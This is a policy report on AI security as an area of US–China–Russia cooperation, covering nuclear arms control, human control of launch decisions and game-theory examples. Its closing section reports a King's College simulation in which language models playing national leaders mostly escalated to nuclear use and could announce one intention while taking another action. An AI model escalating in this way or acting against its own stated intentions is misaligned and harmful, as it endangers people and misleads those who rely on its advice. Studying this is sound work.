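# AI security as an area of cooperation between major powers

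## What AI security, arms control and non-proliferation mean

AI security is the protection of states and people from serious harm by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments and security experts increasingly name it alongside nuclear arms control and nuclear non-proliferation as a field in which the United States, China and Russia could cooperate despite their rivalry. The two nuclear fields have treaties. The main non-proliferation treaty dates from 1968, and the limits that Washington and Moscow put on their long-range nuclear weapons lasted, in one form or another, for more than fifty years. AI security has only looser arrangements so far, such as the channel for serious AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 and the declaration of the Shenzhen summit in November. Whether it belongs with the other two fields depends partly on what the three terms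 cover and which countries count as major powers in each field.

### AI security, AI safety and cybersecurity

English-speaking specialists tend to use "AI safety" for unintended harm, such as when a system carries out its task in a way its makers did not foresee, and "AI security" for intended harm, such as sabotage or theft, though the usage is loose. Governments may find the distinction hard to apply, because a state that suffers damage may not know for some time whether it was intended. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a Georgetown University policy brief by Imbrie and Kania that predates the present generation of chatbots, discusses both kinds of harm, from accidents and unexpected behaviour in military systems to adversaries who corrupt training data. The wide sense of "AI security", which is the one that matters between states, also includes both.

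Cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data against intrusion, only partly overlaps with AI security. Stealing an AI model requires breaking into a computer, and AI can help intruders break in. But an AI system can do great harm on a network that nobody has breached, for instance when a targeting aid misreads a radar image.

Chinese and Russian negotiators face a further difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian word *bezopasnost* each mean both "safety" and "security". The best evidence comes from the *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), which the P5 Working Group compiled in four languages. The P5 are the five states that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The glossary uses *anquan* and *bezopasnost* for both the "security" in "positive security assurances" (promises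 to help a state that faces nuclear aggression) and the "safety" in "nuclear safety" (the prevention of reactor accidents). For "nuclear security", which covers theft, sabotage and similar acts, the Chinese text uses a separate word, *anbao*, and the Russian text adds an adjective to make "physical nuclear *bezopasnost*".

Diplomats can therefore separate the two ideas, but doing so took the five states considerable effort. They set up the working group in 2011, published a first edition in 2015 and needed four more meetings to produce the second. The second edition's foreword still differs between languages, giving 60 as the number of new terms in English but as the total number of entries in Chinese. None of the glossary's seven chapters deals with AI.

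The Chinese word *anquan* can be translated as "safety", "security" or both, so each side can sign the version of a joint AI text that suits it. Golden writes in *Chinese-English Communication Risks* (2024) that communication is more likely to fail where two languages lack equivalent terms or where the equivalents carry different connotations. For example, 17 Chinese technology companies made a pledge in December 2024 whose Chinese title mentions only AI *anquan*, while the English version promises "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western developers think alike about catastrophic risks.

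China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that reading. It cites standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025, also in the name of AI *anquan*, with input from 10 of the 17 companies. Developers must test their models against 31 risks, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions that they update every month. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list of risks. On this view, a Western official who accepts the term "AI safety" in a Chinese text may be agreeing to the protection of China's political system.

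The objection has force, but the standards govern chatbots that companies offer to the Chinese public, so they are weaker evidence of what Chinese diplomats mean when they discuss a military accident or a terrorist attack. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites a statement by the chair of China's main AI conference that called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and criminal networks. But "terrorism" can also be read broadly. In sample questions written to accompany the Chinese standards, academic research and public artwork can count as "terrorism and extremism". A joint text is probably safer if it names the act that both sides want to prevent, such as making a pathogen, and uses general terms only in the preamble.

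### Four kinds of danger

The harms that AI security covers fall into four kinds.

- Accident or loss of control: an AI system does damage that nobody ordered. An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and limited supervision, might receive the instruction to cut costs at an electricity company and switch off a line on which a hospital depends.
- Military escalation: the use of AI by armed forces starts a conflict or makes one worse. A patrol drone with faulty software crosses a border, and commanders on the other side take it for the start of an attack. Xiao Qian, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, expects such mistakes to become likelier, since more autonomous and opaque systems make it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate act.
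- Misuse by non-state actors: a person or group that does not act for a government uses AI to do harm. The usual example is biological. Xiao describes the fear that small groups, or even individuals, could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had.
- Theft or spread of models: a dangerous system ends up with someone who should not have it. An intruder copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a company's servers. Whoever holds the copy can run the model, and the company has no way to call it back. When a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as with an "open-weight" model, the spread needs no thief.

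One event can involve several of these dangers, as when a group steals a model and then misuses it. American officials sometimes treat theft and misuse as one problem. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described planned talks with China as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. It is still useful to distinguish the two, because the major powers' shared interest in preventing misuse doesn't fully extend to theft. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, but either might gain a great deal from a copy of the other's best model, so each may suspect the other of the thefts they are negotiating to prevent.

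### Arms control, non-proliferation and confidence-building

Arms control means limits or rules on weapons that potential enemies agree on to reduce the risk or damage of war. The most recent large example is New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia. It required each side to keep its deployed strategic (long-range) nuclear weapons below fixed ceilings, exchange data about its forces and admit inspectors from the other side. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that Russia deployed only about 704 of its 928 submarine warheads, partly because it had put fewer warheads on each missile to stay within the treaty's ceilings.

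Non-proliferation means preventing more states or groups from acquiring a dangerous capability. Its main instrument is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 member states. As the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) sets out, members without nuclear weapons must not acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers commit under Article VI to pursue disarmament. Members also promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it, and nine states have them today.

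Some authors use "non-proliferation" to cover arms control as well. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, calls limits on existing arsenals "vertical" non-proliferation and the effort to keep weapons from new states "horizontal". The two depend on each other. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and restraint by the states that already had them, so they have less reason to keep the agreement when those arsenals grow. Arms control treaties restrict the major powers themselves, while non-proliferation mostly restricts other states, which may be why rivals have often found non-proliferation easier.

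A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces. For example, China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of missile tests so that neither mistakes a launch for an attack. The agreement does not require either country to give up missiles. Hotlines between capitals serve a similar purpose.

Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, counts such measures as arms control too, following a broad definition that goes back to the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. She argues that states that will not negotiate a binding treaty may still accept smaller steps, and that the officials who take part learn how the other side thinks. That may well be the right policy when binding treaties are out of reach, but the narrower definition preserves a distinction that matters for AI. Limits on weapons usually need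 verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement, because a limit is worth little to a state that cannot tell whether its rival observes it. Advance notice of a missile test needs much less verification, because the launch itself shows whether the notice was true.

### Who the major powers are

The table lists Kristensen and Korda's January 2026 warhead estimates beside each country's position in AI. "Stockpile" means warheads available for use; the last warhead column also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

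| Country | Deployed warheads | Stockpile | Total with retired warheads | Builds frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | No |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Yes |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | Yes |

These figures are approximate. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, some 200 more than Kristensen and Korda estimate. Kristensen and Korda also attach considerable uncertainty to their figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads. Britain, with a stockpile of 225, and France, with 290, matter mainly where the five recognised nuclear powers act together.

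Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes China, Russia and the United States as three nuclear "peers". The term overstates China's position in warheads, since its stockpile is about a sixth the size of the American one and a seventh the size of the Russian one. SIPRI notes in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of what either of the others has now. The case for calling China a peer rests on the growth of its arsenal and its number of launchers. Messmer cites estimates that the arsenal doubled between 2020 and 2025, and Kristensen and Korda report that China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

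The ranking in AI is different. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, come from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and from Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Perry World House describes China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States. No Russian company builds a model in that class, so although Russia has the largest nuclear arsenal in the world, it has little to offer or withhold in an agreement on how companies train and guard frontier models.

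Russia still matters to AI security because a country can use AI in its armed forces without leading in the technology. Imbrie and Kania gave the example of Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead and navigate on its own, which Russia claimed to have tested in October 2025. Talks on the danger of military escalation should therefore include Russia. On the theft or spread of frontier models, an agreement between the United States and China would already bind the two governments whose companies build them.

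### Nuclear cooperation in 2026

The fields meant to serve as the model for AI are themselves in poor condition. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023 because, in Messmer's account, it no longer wanted American inspectors at its facilities. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's central numerical limits for one more year. Messmer suspects that his main motive was cost, given the war in Ukraine, and notes that the offer left out inspections and data exchanges, which were among the most valuable parts of the treaty. Washington had not accepted the offer when she wrote in May 2026.

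This reflects a disagreement about who should take part. The Trump administration has preferred an agreement that includes China, while Russia expects Britain and France to join any comprehensive new treaty. China refuses to take part. Its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, said in April 2026 that the United States was trying to shift its responsibilities "as the country with the largest nuclear arsenal" onto others, although by SIPRI's figures Russia's arsenal is slightly larger. Outsiders also have less information than before. Kristensen and Korda used to draw on the official data that the United States and Russia declared under New START, but that source is gone.

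The NPT's members meet every five years to review the treaty, and the conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without an agreed text. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) identifies the immediate cause as one line in the draft: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never put the document forward.

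Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious talk about disarmament. The quarrel over Iran stopped the text from passing, but the five had already left little in it. Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to strike out specific commitments on their own arsenals, and the draft shrank from thirteen pages to eight. The treaty and its obligations remain in force.

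Negotiators weakened the wording on AI, among other subjects, during drafting. The first version included wording on maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and on reducing the risks new technologies pose to nuclear command systems. By the fourth revision, the negotiators had dropped both and kept a milder reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

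## Why AI security is put on the same list as nuclear weapons

China's government officially grouped AI with nuclear weapons on 27 November 2025, when its State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The paper sets out Beijing's position on nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons, and has a chapter on "emerging fields", namely outer space, cyberspace and AI. In *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, Mokry (2025) compared it with China's two earlier white papers on arms control, from 1995 and 2005, and found AI among the new subjects.

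The short AI section covers only military uses. It calls for people to take ultimate responsibility for the use of weapons, for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control, and for armed forces to follow humanitarian law. It says China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and will take measures against proliferation risks, though it names none. An earlier chapter explains why AI belongs in an arms control paper. Military AI, together with missile defence, space and cyber capabilities, is changing the balance between attack and defence. This affects strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first.

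The AI section leaves out accidents with civilian systems and terrorists' use of chatbots, although a passage on chemical weapons mentions AI as a growing concern. Chinese proposals have since become broader. *China proposes global AI body, urges stronger governance of space, emerging technologies* (Mahmud, 2026) describes a June 2026 white paper that calls for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July, according to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Global Times, 2026), China asked for a global standard for testing the risk large AI models pose to cybersecurity. The standard would also cover civilian models.

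It is unclear how much restraint Beijing would accept for itself. Mokry expects China to help write the rules in new fields while avoiding limits on its own forces. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2025), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, takes the new chapter as a sign that China will be more active in arms control for emerging technologies. He adds that Beijing blames the danger on particular countries' unilateralism more than on the technologies themselves. The AI section fits Mokry's view better, since its promises are too general for another government to check.

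### Where governments place the subject

China's bureaucracy also groups AI with nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence Issues* is one of eight issue pages kept by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Department of Arms Control, next to those on nuclear issues, non-proliferation, and chemical and biological weapons. The ministry lists Sun Xiaobo, who rejected American calls for three-way nuclear talks, as both the department's director general and its coordinator for AI affairs. In August 2026 he spoke at a meeting on AI and human development, and in October he led the Chinese delegation to the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. American diplomats who raise AI with the ministry are therefore likely to meet the officials who handle nuclear arms control.

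Washington has no single counterpart. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes policy as spread across bodies including the White House National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon. The contrast is less sharp inside the State Department. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026), DiNanno told the Senate that he oversees both the bureau for arms control and non-proliferation and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which leads the department's work on AI-related threats to national security. But he presented the new bureau mainly as a way to counter adversaries, and its tasks include "imposing costs" on those who use AI maliciously.

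The officials who speak for American AI policy often work outside arms control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent explained the planned AI dialogue with China in November 2026. A month earlier, President Donald Trump had created a "Super Intelligence Force", using his administration's new name for AI, to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other members are officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. None of them works in arms control. A Chinese negotiator who wants to know what Washington would accept on military AI may have to ask several offices, and perhaps only the president can settle their disagreements.

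Western experts linked AI to nuclear weapons well before these appointments. An early commentary from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Imbrie and Kania's brief, proposed adding AI safety to existing American talks with China and Russia on nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and strategic stability. In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison of Harvard University argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that the United States and China should draw on the history of nuclear diplomacy. They also warned that AI posed a different problem.

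*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes between AI's similarity to nuclear weapons and its overlap with them, which comparisons of the two often obscure. Armed forces can use AI in the systems that warn of an attack and transmit orders. AI might alter the nuclear balance, for instance by helping one side find the other's submarines. An AI-enabled conventional attack might also damage a satellite that serves the enemy's nuclear forces as well as its conventional ones. This overlap would justify putting AI on the agenda of nuclear talks even if AI did not resemble nuclear weapons at all. Perry World House suggests that agreement may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field.

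### The argument and its premises

Dangers outside the nuclear field need a separate argument. Its supporters seldom state it in full, but it has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI would hit both rivals.
2. A few states hold most of the capability.
3. One side's precautions protect the other.
4. Rivals have cooperated on such dangers before.

If all four premises are true, the major powers could gain from an agreement even while remaining enemies, and few enough governments would have to sign it to make it feasible. But each premise holds for only some AI dangers.

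Harm to both rivals is easiest to show for military escalation, because a war between nuclear powers endangers both. American and Chinese experts cited by AsiaOne describe an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which leaves the targeted government only minutes to decide whether its rival interfered on purpose. A pathogen made with the help of AI would also cross borders. But a power cut in Ohio does not harm people in Beijing, and the theft of an AI model from one country may even benefit the other.

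The argument for cooperation on AI security requires a harm large enough that both governments would give something up to avoid it, such as a military crisis that began with a software error. The argument can hold even if AI could not cause a catastrophe on a nuclear scale, which some experts doubt it could. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, reports the view that there is little hard scientific evidence of a threat to human existence, and that a failure of AI in national infrastructure would be serious but limited.

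Frontier AI capability is concentrated in the United States and China. But McNamara expects much of AI to become relatively easy to replicate or adapt after the first heavy investment, so the two leaders may not hold a given capability alone for long. Less advanced models can also cause military accidents. Jiang is concerned about nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, which are developing AI too, and suggests that China talk to Pakistan and that the United States talk to India. An agreement on military accidents between only the United States and China would leave out seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons.

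Whether one side's precautions protect the other depends on the precaution. If China tests its patrol drones until they stop straying across borders, its neighbours are safer, but the drones also become better weapons. CSET warned that cooperation on safety could help a competitor deploy military AI sooner and more effectively. Rules about who may order an attack are more likely to protect both sides than methods that make a system more reliable.

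Rivals can cooperate against shared dangers, as they have on nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States offered to share devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear use. In January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

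American officials now draw a less encouraging lesson from the same history. DiNanno told the Senate that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and all of China's, and that China had expanded its arsenal while the treaty was in force. He claimed that the treaty made this expansion possible, which is hard to test because China faced no limits with or without it. He also called arms control without verification and enforcement an "illusion of security", and his testimony is good evidence of what the present administration will sign.

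### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows when an agreement could help. Two countries each decide whether to take a precaution, such as testing an AI system for several more months before using it. A country that skips the precaution gains *g*, in money or military strength, but raises the chance of a shared disaster by *d*. Each country would lose *L* in the disaster.

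Let *d* = 0.01 and *L* = 1,000. A country that skips the precaution then imposes an expected loss of *dL* = 10 on itself and another 10 on its rival. If both skip it, the risks add up and each country bears an expected loss of 20. The table shows results relative to the case where both take the precaution, which counts as 0 for each.

| Gain from skipping (*g*) | One skips: result for that country | One skips: result for its rival | Both skip: result for each |
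|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| 15 | +5 | −10 | −5 |
| 25 | +15 | −10 | +5 |

When *g* = 5, a country loses more than it gains by skipping the precaution, whatever its rival does. Each country therefore takes the precaution out of self-interest, without needing an agreement.

When *g* = 15, a country does better by 5 if it skips the precaution, again whatever the rival does. Both therefore skip it, and both end up 5 worse off than if both had taken it. A deal would help them, but each would still gain by cheating on it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

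When *g* = 25, each country gets +5 without the precaution. Both prefer this to the outcome with it, so they have no reason to make a deal.

A deal is useful, then, only when *g* lies between *dL* and 2*dL*, here between 10 and 20. Governments have to guess whether they are in this range, because nobody knows the true values of *d* and *L*. If research showed that skipping raised the chance of disaster by 0.02 instead of 0.01, the range would move to between 20 and 40. Two countries with *g* = 25 would then have a reason to negotiate, and two countries with *g* = 15 would take the precaution without a deal.

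So far *g* has been a benefit in its own right, like a new medicine, which one country can enjoy without loss to the other. American officials often describe a different kind of gain. Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported the treasury secretary's view in June. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", a remark that appears in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

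Suppose *g* is only an advantage over the rival. Whatever one country gains by skipping, the other loses, and if both skip, the advantages cancel out.

| Advantage from skipping (*g*) | One skips: result for that country | One skips: result for its rival | Both skip: result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −15 | −20 |
| 15 | +5 | −25 | −20 |
| 25 | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Each country still takes the precaution alone when *g* = 5 and still wants to skip it when *g* is 15 or 25. But if both skip it, each now ends up 20 worse off at every value of *g*, because they run the extra risk and neither gets ahead. A deal would therefore help both even at *g* = 25. It would also be harder to trust, because a country that keeps its word while the other cheats now loses 35 instead of 10. Each country therefore has much more reason to demand proof.

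This result assumes that the rivals are evenly matched. If the American government expected to keep a lead worth 25 even if both countries skipped, it would expect to end up with 25 − 20 = +5 and refuse the deal, while China would face −25 − 20 = −45. If both governments expect to win the race, both will refuse, even though at least one of them will be wrong.

The example also assumes that the two countries' risks add up. This fits military accidents, but a terrorist who wants to misuse a model needs only one that is poorly guarded. If negligence by either country alone creates the full risk of 0.01, taking the precaution doesn't reduce the risk when the other country skips it. With *g* = 5, each country will take the precaution if it expects the other to do so (a payoff of 0 rather than −5) and skip it if it expects the other to skip (−5 rather than −10). Neither has a reason to cheat on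 an agreement to take the precaution, so a credible assurance may be enough.

Where governments could gain by cheating, they can move in small steps so that each loses little if it misjudges its rival. McNamara suggests adapting "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", a Cold War idea in which one side makes a modest concession and goes further only if the other matches it. This approach depends on each side being able to see what the other has done, which is easier with missiles than with software.

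### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

McNamara also sets out the case of critics who think nuclear lessons distract from the new rules that AI needs. These critics can point to several real differences between AI and nuclear weapons, though some matter less than they first appear to.

AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear weapons do. It may help doctors find treatments and engineers cut carbon emissions, so a country would give up much more by accepting a general limit on AI than by accepting a limit on warheads. The usual reply is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons but still allows them reactors. An AI agreement could likewise forbid a particular act, such as launching a nuclear weapon without a human decision, without restricting medical research.

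That works for rules about how states use AI, but less well for rules about who may have it. In its white paper, China's State Council Information Office accuses "a handful of countries" of restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of non-proliferation. American export controls on advanced chips are an obvious target. Any proposal to keep powerful AI out of dangerous hands will raise the suspicion that it is meant to keep China behind.

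Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments own and guard nuclear weapons. McNamara notes that Washington has less control over these companies and may hesitate to regulate them strictly for fear of slowing the innovation on which its military lead depends. But Perry World House sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because they mean that some of the standards and tests that govern it are already public, and negotiators can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme.

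Chemical weapons offer a closer precedent than nuclear weapons for inspecting civilian industry. According to China's State Council Information Office, international inspectors had made 701 visits to sites in China under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, including 508 to civilian industrial facilities. So even a secretive government can open civilian industry to foreign inspectors when it wants to. An AI company may have more to lose from a visitor than a chemical plant does, because a thief could copy its most valuable asset in full.

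AI also changes quickly, so an agreement might be obsolete before it took effect. Perry World House accepts that this is an obstacle but thinks people exaggerate it. Military risk depends less on the pace of research than on how quickly armed forces can absorb its results, because they have to work each new tool into their training, doctrine and routines. That takes years, so an agreement reached now would still apply to capabilities they were only beginning to master.

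The reply is persuasive for nuclear forces, where commanders have strong reasons to be cautious, but less so for conventional war. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. He may have overstated the change, but his account still suggests that some armed forces adopt AI quickly. Terrorists have no doctrine to rewrite and can try out a new model on the day of its release, so the pace of research matters a great deal for misuse.

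AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that it leaves little physical trace. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a trained model is a set of files, and the data centre that runs it may serve both a hospital and an army. Training a frontier model does require large buildings full of specialised chips, and most ideas for verification start with those buildings. However, an inspector can't learn what a model can do just by finding the building that houses it.

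Inspecting military systems more closely raises a problem that affects all arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both, and they see this as the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. AI may make the problem worse, because an inspector who learned enough about a military AI system to judge its abilities might also learn how to copy or defeat it. Notifications and hotlines largely avoid this problem, which is one reason to expect them before any limit on the technology.

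The last difference is that it is harder to tell who would gain from an agreement on AI. American and Soviet negotiators could count missiles and agree on equal ceilings. No comparable measure exists for AI, and a rule on testing might erode the leader's advantage or make it permanent. Perry World House lists among the obstacles to agreement the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new. Jiang considers misjudgement a danger in itself. If a government believed that AI made a disarming first strike possible, it might decide it had to strike before its rival did. He recommends that the two countries discuss such expectations directly.

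Uncertainty about who will lead can also make agreement easier. A government that doesn't know whether it will be ahead in five years has some reason to accept a rule that treats the leader and the follower alike. This reasoning is unlikely to persuade a government that expects to win. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in June that China getting ahead was the biggest risk, and in November that the dialogue with Beijing would guard against shared risks. The two positions are compatible if Washington wants to make a disaster less likely without giving up any of its lead, but it could then accept only precautions that do little to reduce that lead.

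## Human control over nuclear weapons and over attacks on nuclear command

The United States and China can promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches without weakening their positions in AI. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping made such a promise in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The promise is narrow, and much of the later debate concerns what it leaves out.

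### The Lima statement

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records the commitment in one sentence, which says that both presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". On the rest of military AI, they agreed only that their countries should weigh the risks and develop the technology prudently. The readout is the US government's account, not a joint text, though the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary made the same point about nuclear weapons.

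Little about the negotiation is public. Biden and Xi had agreed to work on AI risk at their previous summit, at Woodside in California in November 2023. Their governments then held talks on AI and co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. The fullest account of what followed is the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), in which Biden's national security adviser took questions in Lima. A reporter said China had refused months earlier to join a declaration from a meeting in Seoul against using AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan referred the question to Beijing. When another reporter pressed him, he said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now. China's position had apparently changed, but Sullivan didn't explain why or say whether Washington had offered anything in return.

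Sullivan worried about the longer-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field, though he did not believe that anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He thought the two countries should "start somewhere" with a basic principle and build on it. He described the statement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning efforts to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control. He had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would act on it.

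The wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information a leader bases that decision on, a threat to use them, or an order that puts nuclear forces on alert. It contains no rule for cyberattacks, no definition of human control and no means of checking compliance, and Russia took no part.

Britain and France have made a broader commitment to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This covers the systems that warn of an attack ("informing") and the crews that carry out an order ("executing"). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

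### From early warning to launch order

Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Each country arranges these differently and keeps the details secret. The table shows a simplified version of the usual sequence and lists tasks that AI could take on while a person still makes the final decision.

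| Stage | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars pick up signs of a missile launch | Separate launches from other sources of heat or radar echoes |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is under way and who began it | Combine data from many sensors into one estimate |
| Advice | Advisers brief the leader and set out possible responses | Predict the enemy's next move; draft and rank the responses |
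| Decision | The leader orders or withholds nuclear use | Nothing that replaces the leader's choice |
| Transmission | The order travels to the forces with codes that prove it is genuine | Route the message around damaged networks |
| Execution | Crews check the order and launch | Compare codes; update the missiles' targets |

The Lima wording covers only the decision, so a state could use AI at every other stage and still truthfully say that a person decides.

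A calculation with invented numbers shows why the earlier stages matter. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the daily chance of a surprise attack in peacetime is one in a million, a million days would bring about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so any one alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If the daily chance rises to one in a thousand in a severe crisis, a million days would bring about 1,000 real attacks and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 91 per cent chance of being real.

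The equipment is equally accurate in both cases, but the political situation differs, and a leader may be able to assess that situation better than the software can. A leader who sees only that the system is "99.99 per cent reliable" will probably take a peacetime alarm far too seriously.

Better software could also reduce false alarms. If AI cut them to one day in 100,000, the chance that a peacetime alarm was real would rise from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and duty officers would have far fewer alarms to dismiss. Governments therefore have a legitimate reason to resist a complete ban on AI in command systems.

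Assessment and advice are harder to test than detection, because there is no data from past nuclear wars to test them on. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an opinion article for the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, Kimball (2026) warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that omits more creative solutions. He also points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, which is especially dangerous with systems that sound confident when they are wrong.

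### What language models advise in simulated crises

The public evidence on AI advice in nuclear crises comes mostly from simulations with commercial language models. Payne ran the most widely reported of these at King's College London and described it in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

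On every turn each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne also gave actions at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

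The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, as a percentage of its 14 appearances. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

"Tactical" use means striking a military target with a smaller nuclear weapon, and "strategic" threats are threats against cities. Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made its chosen action more extreme. In one of these games, it had chosen tactical strikes it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

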